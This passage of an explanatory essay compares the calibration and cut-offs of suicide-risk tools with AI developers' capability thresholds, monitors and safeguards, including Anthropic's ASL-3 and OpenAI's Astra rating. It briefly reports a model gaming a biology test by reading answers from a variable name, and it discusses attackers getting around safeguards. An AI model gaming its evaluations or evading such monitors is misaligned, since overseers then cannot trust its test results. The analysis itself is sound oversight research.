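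OxMIS, the tool for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders, has had a larger test. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) found adequate calibration in Swedish patients from regions not used to build the tool. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to a whole country's patients, of whom 1,475 died by suicide within a year. That is well above the 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve. Both OxSATS tests had fewer than 200.

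The Finnish predictions differed from the observed risk by 0.2 percentage points on average. This is less impressive given that only 1.1% of the patients died by suicide, so predicting no risk for anyone would have been off by just 1.1 points. The plot is more convincing, because predictions up to 5% closely matched the outcomes. Above 5%, which covered 1.3% of patients, OxMIS overestimated risk by as much as 11.4 points. The public version of the calculator avoids this problem by never giving a figure above 5%, which reduces the largest error to 0.5 points.

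The limit also shows the most that clinicians can learn from the tool. Even among patients given its highest figure, about 19 in 20 will not die by suicide within the year. Calibration doesn't raise a low PPV, but it keeps clinicians from mistaking a 5% risk for a 50% one.

A tool can lose its calibration as the population changes. In the Finnish study, which covered 1996 to 2017, 1.1% of patients died by suicide within a year. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, studied Finnish patients from 2011 to 2020 and found rates of 0.7% for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 0.5% for bipolar disorder. They rebuilt OxMIS as two models, using recent Swedish data. Both were generally well calibrated in Finland, although the schizophrenia model overstated the odds by about 18% until the researchers corrected its intercept.

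### One Static-99R score with several reoffending rates

Violence tools have the same problem, and courts may rely on the probabilities. The Static-99R is a ten-item scale for men convicted of sexual offences, and assessors can look up the reoffending rate for each score. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) combined 23 samples with 8,106 people in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment*. The scale ranked offenders very consistently across the samples, but the reoffending rate for each score varied widely. Helmus and Thornton (2015) reported in *Stability And Predictive And Incremental Accuracy Of The Individual Items Of Static-99r* that the predicted rate for a score of 2 was 3% in some samples and 20% in others. They wrote that this variation had "thoroughly undermined" the idea that each score has a single rate.

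The scale's developers responded by publishing more than one table of rates, so the assessor has to choose one. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R* summarises Lee and Hanson's 2021 update. In ordinary samples from prison and probation systems, the five-year rate for a score of 2 was 4.6%, down from 5.6% in the 2016 tables. For people with the same score whom the authorities had already identified as high risk, it was 11.3%. The choice of table therefore more than doubles the stated risk at this score, but it makes little difference at scores of 6 and above. Lee and Hanson recommend the ordinary table unless there is a strong reason to use the other.

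A small Swedish study supports that advice. Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, followed 100 men for five years after release. The ordinary table fitted far better than the high-risk table, even though all the men had undergone a psychiatric investigation before sentencing, which might have seemed a clear reason to use the high-risk one. The ordinary table still predicted about 16 reoffenders when there were 11, but with so few cases, the gap could be due to chance.

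### Expert forecasts of AI and biological risk

Capability thresholds come with no probability, so nobody can check their calibration. To get a probability of catastrophe, people have to ask experts or build a model. Either way, they have nothing like the count of deaths that Lagerberg and colleagues could compare with the prediction in Oxford.

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question was about 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from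 large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, because the chance of that is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ruling out 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 200 years without one, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score, and some have already been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that AI had crossed one critical threshold early that year, although most experts had not expected this until 2030. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with novices, overestimating how much the models of mid-2025 would help them. If we knew only about the first error, we might raise every estimate of biological risk, which could be a mistake.

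According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) came closer to the trial's result than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen one another's, which may mean that they learned from the evidence or that they copied one another. One trial is far too little to measure anyone's calibration, which requires checking across many forecasts whether, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

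### Following a risk model from input to output

A quantitative risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates each one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI raises the share of people able to synthesise a virus by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning an attack. It estimates that the annual risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

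The 12,000 deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all without an epidemic. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The total therefore depends heavily on how deadly an epidemic would be, and there is very little evidence on that.

Researchers can test the first input, however. So few people completed the novice trial's core tasks that the true effect of AI could have been anywhere from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. A 10-point rise is just outside that range, so the best available evidence did not support using it in a risk calculation for the models in the trial. A newer model may well have a larger effect.

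Models of cyber risk tend to use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes them because they can combine different kinds of evidence and change as new evidence arrives. Its case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing emails, and people click on 6% of those and 3% of the rest (these numbers are invented). The network predicts a 4.5% overall click rate. If someone clicks, the probability that AI wrote the email rises from 50% to 67%. A company could compare the predicted 4.5% with its own records within weeks.

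Where there are no records, the numbers come from judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with an estimate of the risk without AI and then estimates how AI changes each step. The estimates come from human experts and language models in Delphi exercises, where participants give figures and revise them over several rounds. Comparing the two groups is useful, but they could agree and both be wrong, so it can't replace comparing their estimates with what happens.

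Nuclear engineers, who use similar methods, often know how frequently a pump or valve fails, but no equivalent figures exist for the parts of an AI model. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore ask assessors for a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and a written account of their assumptions. Reporting a band of one in 1,000 to one in 100 is more honest than reporting 0.37%, though it may not settle a decision if the acceptable limit falls inside the band.

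Anthropic's Risk Reports sometimes express a conclusion in words, such as the February 2026 finding of very little risk from automated research. One reader may take this to mean a one in 100 chance, and another reader one in a million. Outsiders can criticise the argument, as METR did, but they can't check the calibration of a conclusion without a number. A developer could improve on this by stating a range of probabilities, the period it covers and exactly which events would count.

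### What a run of tests without a failure can rule out

Developers do have one kind of frequency, which is how often a model fails in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share p of uses. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

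(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. Over 10 million uses, that would be 30,000 failures.

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

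These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But they hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes ten questions and rewords each 100 times, the 1,000 results may contain little more information than ten would, and the limit could be closer to 26% than to 0.3%.

It is harder to find test cases that resemble the ones we want to predict. Most users never look for a way around a model's safeguards, while an attacker may spend weeks on it and share the method with others. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to how often that attacker would succeed. The Oxford study had a milder form of this problem, since OxSATS, which had predicted the right number of deaths among Swedish patients, got the number wrong for English ones.

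### Predictions that developers could score now

Psychiatrists partly get around the rarity of suicide by studying self-harm. AI developers could similarly make predictions about events that happen often enough to count, such as:

- whether the next model will pass a particular test, or break into a simulated company network within a set time
- what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help
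- how many hours outside testers will need to get past a new safeguard
- how often employees will click on phishing emails written by AI
- what share of account bans will be reversed on appeal.

Each prediction needs a probability or a range, and the developer has to record it before the result is known. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

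Checking a developer's stated probabilities takes more than a handful of predictions. If a developer gives ten independent events a 10% chance each and two happen, there is little reason to worry, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see two or more about a quarter of the time. If it gives 100 such events a 10% chance each and 20 happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low. Anthropic could have a usable record within about two years if it included a few dozen predictions in each of its regular Risk Reports.

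Scores on these questions would be mainly useful for finding people whose estimates deserve less weight. If a developer's forecasts about its own next model are regularly wrong, readers have good reason to distrust its estimate of something much rarer. Good scores would not prove that the same people can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory trial, for example, can measure how much a model helps novices, but not how much that help raises the risk of an outbreak.

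## Choosing cut-offs and risk tiers

A doctor who trusts a stated risk of 3% still has to decide whether to act on it. A service that wants its doctors to decide consistently needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on what happens to the patients above it. The two sides in the dispute over suicide prediction often have different consequences in mind.

### Probabilities or categories

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that critics of suicide prediction, particularly in Britain and Australia, have judged it by the wrong standards. Critics often assume that every tool has to sort patients into high and low risk. OxSATS instead gives each patient a probability, as the Framingham score does for heart disease, and turning that probability into a category loses information. If a clinic calls everyone with a risk of 2% or more "high risk", a patient at 2.1% gets the same label as one at 10%, but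 a different label, and perhaps different treatment, from one at 1.9%.

They also object to judging a model by its PPV, because the PPV changes with the cut-off. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* recommends a cut-off of 6 for ordinary screening for suicide attempt risk, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 86%. Only about 5% of people score 9 or more. Raising the cut-off to 9 would flag fewer people and miss more cases, but the same questionnaire would probably have a higher PPV.

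No single cut-off suits every decision. A doctor deciding whether to refer a patient might accept a higher risk if the patient has strong support at home, and some doctors worry more than others about missing a suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel therefore want researchers to judge a model mainly on its discrimination and calibration, which don't depend on a cut-off. They would let the model's users choose a cut-off that fits the decision.

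A clinician who knows a patient's probability of suicide still has to decide whether to phone them, so probabilities don't get rid of categories. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that guidelines may need to name a probability at which to recommend a treatment. But a service that has probabilities can set its own cut-off for each treatment, rather than use the one somebody else chose when defining a label. This advantage depends on calibration. OxSATS predicted 186 suicides in Oxford when 106 occurred, so a clinic there that acted at a predicted risk of 1% would, on average, have been acting at a real risk of about 0.6%.

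### How low a useful PPV can be

A tool's usefulness also depends on what happens after it flags someone. In an economic study of American primary care, cited by Seyedsalehi and Fazel, Ross and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a suicide model would have to be for a treatment to be worth its cost, assuming a specificity of 95%.

| Treatment for flagged patients | PPV needed, suicide attempts | PPV needed, suicide deaths |
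|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At a PPV of 0.07%, a service would phone about 1,400 people for each one who would otherwise die by suicide. Carter and Spittal's rule of thumb, a PPV above 80%, is more than 1,000 times as high. They would also accept a lower PPV for a cheap and harmless treatment. Simon's model has a PPV of 0.3%, which would meet both of Ross's requirements for deaths. The comparison is rough, because Simon's patients attended specialist clinics and the 0.3% covers only 90 days.

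These results come from economic models, which assume that the treatment works about as well in practice as it did in research. Ross and colleagues also counted costs from the health service's perspective, which normally leaves out costs such as a patient's time off work. In another economic model, using OxMIS with a 1% cut-off saved English specialist services money and slightly improved patients' health. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study testing whether patients do better when clinicians use a suicide prediction model. They also acknowledged that staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

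In Pokorny's study, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong, and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients predicted to be at low risk. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) conclude that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for preventing suicide, and that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

Their objection is strongest where a flag leads to coercion. A PPV of 3.7% means about 26 false alarms for each correct flag. Phoning 26 people unnecessarily does little harm, and some may be glad of the call, but detaining 26 people to hold one who would have died is very hard to defend. The objection is also strong where a flag decides who gets care, because a service that treated only Pokorny's high-risk patients would have turned away most of those who later died. Ross's figures don't apply to either case, since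 they concern offering flagged patients something extra without taking anything from the rest.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to weigh correct flags against false alarms on one scale. The user first chooses p, the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. A doctor who sets p at 2% is willing to treat 49 people unnecessarily to reach one who needs treatment, so each false alarm cancels 1/49 of a correct flag. In general it cancels p / (1 − p). For n patients, with TP correct flags and FP false alarms:

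net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients will come to harm, and that its tool has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 92%. Out of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 10 of the 20 who will come to harm and about 78 of the other 980. At p = 2%, its net benefit is 0.01 − 0.0784/49, or 0.0084, which is equivalent to finding 8.4 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The clinic can compare this with the net benefit of treating everyone or no one.

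| Risk at which acting becomes worthwhile (p) | Treat everyone | Use the tool | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.0101** | 0.0092 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | **0.0084** | 0 |
| 20% | −0.2250 | −0.0096 | **0** |

If a phone call is worthwhile at a risk of 1%, the clinic should phone everybody without using the tool. If a treatment is worthwhile at 2%, the clinic should use the tool to decide who gets it. For an intervention so burdensome that it is justified only at 20%, acting on the tool's flags does more harm than doing nothing.

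The tool is worth using only if p lies between the risk among unflagged patients and the PPV, which here are 1.1% (10 out of about 912) and 11.3% (10 out of about 88). If p is below 1.1%, treatment is worthwhile even for unflagged patients, and if it is above 11.3%, treatment isn't worthwhile for anyone. A phone call and a compulsory admission have very different values of p, so Ross and Nielssen can both be right about tools with similar PPVs.

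With a tool that gives probabilities, the clinic could move the cut-off whenever p changed, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of values of p, a method called decision curve analysis. The method doesn't determine what p should be. Patients, clinicians and the people who pay for care have to choose it by deciding how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed case.

An AI developer can use the same rule to decide whether a capability test is worth acting on. The invented test from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If half of new models have the dangerous ability, 18% of the models that test negative have it too. A developer that considers safeguards worthwhile when a model has at least a 10% chance of having the ability should then put them on every new model, whatever the test result. If only 5% of new models have the ability, it is present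 in about 1.2% of those that test negative and 30% of those that test positive, so the same developer should add safeguards only to models that test positive. OpenAI rated all six of its 2026 models in the earlier table at least High in biology and cybersecurity, so testing for High may no longer change much in those areas, although testing for Critical still does.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and the "zone of ambiguity"

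In 2025 Anthropic's policy set a low bar for acting by counting an undecided result as a positive one. It required stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but the company began preparing them because it expected a later model might. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model needed them, though it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards.

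Anthropic chose safeguards that would do fairly little harm if the alarm proved false. Its new classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another set of more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic expected to block some legitimate queries by mistake, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. It makes sense to act on a modest chance that the model has the ability when the response is this narrow and reversible.

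Nine months later Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could tell whether they had passed it. The company continued to add safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its case was weak when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one. A low cut-off suits a company deciding on its own safeguards but works less well as a public warning, because outsiders learn less from a positive rating if the company can give one just because it is unsure.

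### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt about Astra but resolved it within weeks. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it immediately began treating the model as possibly Critical. Staff moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent. They also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it would delay the release.

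On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system were important evidence, alongside the benchmark results. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first only to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

OpenAI released Astra only two days after the rating, but it had been working on the safeguards for weeks. It trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. In tests of such attempts, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorised, and restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding before starting this work, it would have had to release Astra later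 or with weaker safeguards.

Readers can't tell from one correct warning how often OpenAI's doubts are justified. They would also need to know how many models OpenAI at first couldn't clear but later found to be below the threshold.

### The costs of erring each way

If a developer rates a model too high, it loses time and computing power, and its users can't use the model for some legitimate work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Astra rating doesn't account for all of this delay and extra computing, because OpenAI imposed the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and would have tightened its security whatever the rating.

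Blocked work matters especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need some of the same techniques as attackers. For example, defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw can really be exploited. According to Astra's system card, the model completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits with ordinary access, and 92% for organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. A false alarm about a defender can therefore leave a real flaw unrepaired, which harms safety as well as convenience. By vetting users, OpenAI can reduce that risk while keeping the restriction for everyone else.

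A developer that rates a model too low may release a dangerous ability without the safeguards it needs. The possible harm is far greater than the cost of safeguards and delay, but it may never happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards and delay cost $200 million. If the model has the ability, releasing it without safeguards adds a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage, and safeguards would remove all of that added risk. They prevent $2 billion of expected damage if the model has the ability and nothing if it doesn't, so they are worth their cost once the chance that it has the ability exceeds 10%.

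| Added chance of $200 billion in damage | Chance of having the ability at which safeguards pay for themselves |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

The answer can be anything from acting on slight suspicion to acting only when certain, depending on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A hospital can at least measure some of the inputs to p, such as how often a treatment works. A developer can estimate what its safeguards cost but has to guess at their benefit, so it can't use this method to justify a precise cut-off for a whole tier.

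A developer can still rank its safeguards by how burdensome they are, and start the lighter, reversible ones at a lower level of suspicion. Tiers make this harder because they tie safeguards with very different burdens to a single cut-off. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes acted before a model reached the relevant tier. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Similarly, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious monitoring alerts is false. Pausing one task is a minor disruption, so weak evidence is enough to justify it.

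### Safety margins below a threshold

A developer can also act early by setting an alarm below the threshold itself, as Google does with its "early warning alert threshold". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert for cyberattacks. Google thought that a revision within the next few months might reach the full threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues recommend such margins to allow for measurement uncertainty.

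The size of the margin should depend on how noisy the test is. Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous at a true score of 80, and that a model's measured score varies around its true score with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the alarm is set at 80, a model that has just reached the danger point will score below it half the time. Setting the alarm at 72 reduces that to about 5% of the time, but a model with a true score of 72, which is still safely below the danger point, will then set off the alarm half the time. Adding a margin lowers the cut-off, which increases sensitivity but also causes more false alarms.

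The margin also has to cover any improvement before the next test. If models gain 10 points between tests, a margin of 8 can be too small even with a perfect test, because a model could pass at 71 and reach 81 before the next one. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reported that it could not predict confidently enough with its methods to set such a buffer, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Better testing reduces the noise, but a longer interval gives models more time to improve, so the change could have required a larger margin.

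Even the cut-offs on individual tests are partly matters of judgement. For a set of virology questions, OpenAI set the cut-off at 31%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. OpenAI had no such obvious reference point for its newer tests of Critical capability in biology. It chose most of those cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, called them preliminary, and expects to change them. Astra scored well below the cut-off on some of these tests, such as 0.45 against 0.75 for predicting how coronaviruses enter cells. When a score is that far below, adjusting the cut-off is less likely to change the result.

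### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

A hospital short of beds could raise its SAD PERSONS score for admission from seven to eight, which would classify fewer patients as high-risk without making any of them safer. A developer could do the same by rewording a threshold that its next model is about to reach. The developer has a stronger motive, since a lower rating may let it avoid a delay.

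Anthropic's revisions in 2026 are a good test of this worry. On 10 February the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and two weeks later it issued version 3.0, which reworded the threshold. The old wording concerned automating entry-level research work and the new wording concerns doubling the speed of AI progress, so a model could conceivably meet either one first. The timing is what a sceptic would expect, but it is also consistent with the company having discovered that the old wording was too vague to apply, which is one of the reasons it gave.

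In April, Anthropic clarified that AI had to double the rate of progress in capabilities, not just researchers' productivity, to reach the threshold. This probably made the threshold harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast. Anthropic said that it had always meant the stricter reading and that the change did not significantly alter the policy. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason could justify either a higher or a lower bar, so readers have to compare the two wordings to see which way it moved. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up versions.

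The rewording did not keep Anthropic below its AI research threshold for long. In November the company declared the threshold met, based on a forecast, which is evidence against the most cynical explanation for the rewording. But the consequences of crossing a threshold had also changed. Version 3.0 turned some of the safeguards for higher tiers into recommendations to the whole industry, and Axios reported that Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. That may be true, but a company gives up less by admitting it has crossed a threshold if the admission no longer commits it to stop.

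Readers should therefore compare the safeguards as well as the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard somewhat less demanding without changing the capability threshold that triggers it. Previously, the only threats the standard excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

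Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the planned rewrite of OpenAI's framework to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which is when a rewrite is most open to suspicion. But OpenAI has so far rated its models, including Astra, under the existing wording.

OpenAI did replace two of its three tests for Critical capability in biology, and it gave sensible reasons. In one of the old tests, early versions of a model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a variable. In the other, a computer prediction stood in for real laboratory results. OpenAI reported Astra's scores on the old tests one last time alongside the new ones. Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them, so the change did not affect its rating.

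Newman and colleagues would go further and give governments, academics and civil society a part in setting thresholds, as happens with food and medicines. Outsiders would have less reason to move a threshold to suit a launch, but they might also be slower to fix a bad one. Anthropic fixed the ambiguity in version 3.0 within six weeks. Whenever a developer revises a threshold, it could rate its current models under both the old and new wording, as OpenAI did with its biology tests. The developer could then still act quickly, and there would be much less suspicion that it had moved the threshold to suit a launch.

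## Judging what a negative result can rule out

Hospitals usually act on a high-risk rating, and developers act when they find a model has reached a threshold. Both tend to carry on as planned after a low rating or a clean test, so a false negative can go unnoticed until somebody is harmed. People often defend a negative result by quoting its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases in which the outcome does not occur. For a rare outcome, the NPV is high even when the test is poor.

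### Why suicide tools nearly always have a high NPV

Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 50% sensitivity and 92% specificity on 100,000 patients, of whom 0.5% will die by suicide within a year.

| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 250 | 7,960 | 8,210 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 91,540 | 91,790 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The NPV is 91,540 out of 91,790, or 99.7%. A clinician who called every patient low risk would be right 99.5% of the time. The tool adds 0.2 percentage points, and half of the suicides occur among the patients it did not flag.

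The remaining risk is more useful than the NPV. It is 0.27% among unflagged patients, compared with 0.5% for the whole group, so a negative result roughly halves the risk. The negative likelihood ratio measures this reduction without depending on the base rate. It is the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds, and it equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.50 / 0.92 = 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the result changes nothing, and a ratio of 0 means it rules the condition out.

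For the machine-learning models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, the pooled negative likelihood ratio for suicide was 0.6. The negative predictive value was 99%, but at the base rate of 0.7%, calling everyone low risk would also have been right about 99% of the time.

Two studies in that review show how little the NPV depends on finding the cases. Zheng 2020 predicted self-harm among general hospital patients and missed 93% of cases, but its NPV was 99.8% because only 0.2% of the patients harmed themselves. Jiang 2024 studied people with depression and missed 86% of cases. Its model had twice the sensitivity of Zheng's, but its NPV was only 69.7% because a third of the sample harmed themselves.

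### Suicides among patients rated low risk

A service can learn more by asking what share of the people who died had a low rating. That share was 55% in Spittal's pooled cohort studies and 44% for the older tools that Large and colleagues reviewed. Lower-risk groups account for so many deaths because they contain most of the patients. If 80 of every 100 patients are in the lower-risk group, and the suicide rates match those Large found (0.9% in the lower-risk group and 5.5% in the higher-risk group), the lower-risk group accounts for about 40% of the suicides.

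The share is higher still when British clinicians judge risk in ordinary practice. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026), from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, reports that 18,602 people in the UK and Jersey died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services from 2013 to 2023. Clinicians had judged the immediate risk at the last contact to be low or absent for 11,750 of them, or 81% of those with a recorded judgement. The proportion did not change over the period.

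Some of those judgements may have been right at the time. They concerned immediate risk, and about 54% of the patients had their last contact more than a week before they died. But the other 46% had contact with services in their final week. Even if all of the 19% whom clinicians judged to be at higher risk belonged to this group, more than half of the group would still have had a low rating. (This assumes that patients with no recorded judgement were similar to the rest.)

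The inquiry counts only people who died, so the 81% does not show that the ratings were worthless. If clinicians rated 95% of all their patients as low or no risk, to use an invented figure, the other 5% would account for 19% of suicides, nearly four times their share of patients. Patients with a low rating would still have about 85% of the average risk. Such ratings would help identify some people in greater danger, but a low rating would provide very little reassurance.

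Effective care could also raise the share of deaths that occur among patients rated low risk, by saving some of those rated high risk. Large and colleagues could not measure this effect because none of the studies they reviewed tested what happened when high-risk patients got extra care.

A patient's own answers do not dependably rule out suicide either. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies of 4.7 million people who had been assessed for suicidal thoughts. About 59% of those who later died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts at the assessment. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97% across studies. Among psychiatric patients, the pooled sensitivity was 46% and the specificity 81%, so not expressing suicidal thoughts lowered the odds of suicide by only about a third.

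Patients may hide suicidal thoughts, perhaps because they fear being admitted to hospital, or the thoughts may begin after the assessment. Thoughts that began later must account for some of the cases, since the cohort studies followed people for nine years on average. A more skilful interview might uncover hidden thoughts, but only another assessment can detect those that begin later.

False reassurance occurs when people become less cautious because of a low-risk result that doesn't justify it. The inquiry's figures show that a low rating often preceded a suicide, but they don't show that anyone received less care because of the rating. A clinician who rates someone as low risk may still arrange an appointment for the next day. To show that low ratings reduced care, researchers would need to compare the care given to similar patients with different ratings.

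### Whether clinicians do better without a tool

Critics of suicide models often argue that clinicians might deny treatment to someone who needs it because of a negative prediction. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, reply that clinicians may predict no better without a model. They cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies of patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, in which clinicians' judgements predicted suicide little better than several individual facts about the patient did on their own. They also cite a meta-analysis of seven studies of patients treated for suicidal behaviour, in which clinicians' assessments were only weakly associated with later suicide.

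Some reviewers concluded that clinicians should assess what patients need and stop trying to estimate risk. Kessler and colleagues object that a patient's needs depend partly on the risk, so clinicians who follow this advice will still estimate it, only less openly. Kessler and colleagues would give clinicians the model's result as one input to the care plan.

The reply is a persuasive argument against relying on unaided judgement, but it doesn't make a model's negative results safer. The evidence for it is also mostly indirect. Large and colleagues found no study of clinicians' everyday informal judgements, and no study that followed patients for less than a month. Kessler's own model doesn't cleanly separate the two methods, because one of its 25 most important predictors was a high-risk flag on the patient's record from before admission.

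Kessler's results also show that a model can identify a low-risk group if the cut-off is low enough. The researchers used records of 391,018 psychiatric admissions of American veterans, building the model on the earlier admissions and testing it on the later ones. The results below cover the year after discharge, and the last column is an estimate based on an overall suicide rate of about 0.28%.

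| Share of patients flagged | Share of suicides among unflagged patients | Risk of suicide for an unflagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 45% | 0.16% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.07% |

A service with enough staff to give intensive support to 5% of patients could reasonably choose the patients flagged in the first row. Treating the other 95% as safe would be a mistake, because their risk is only slightly below average. The 40% of patients left unflagged in the last row had about a quarter of the average risk, which is a much better reason for reassurance. A service that wants to use the same model both to choose patients for intensive support and to identify patients at low risk therefore needs two cut-offs.

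In the last row, none of the suicides in the first week after discharge were among the lowest-risk 40% of patients, but the published percentages imply that there were only about 29 suicides in that period. With so few, the true share in the lowest-risk group could be as high as 10%.

### What a clean capability test leaves open

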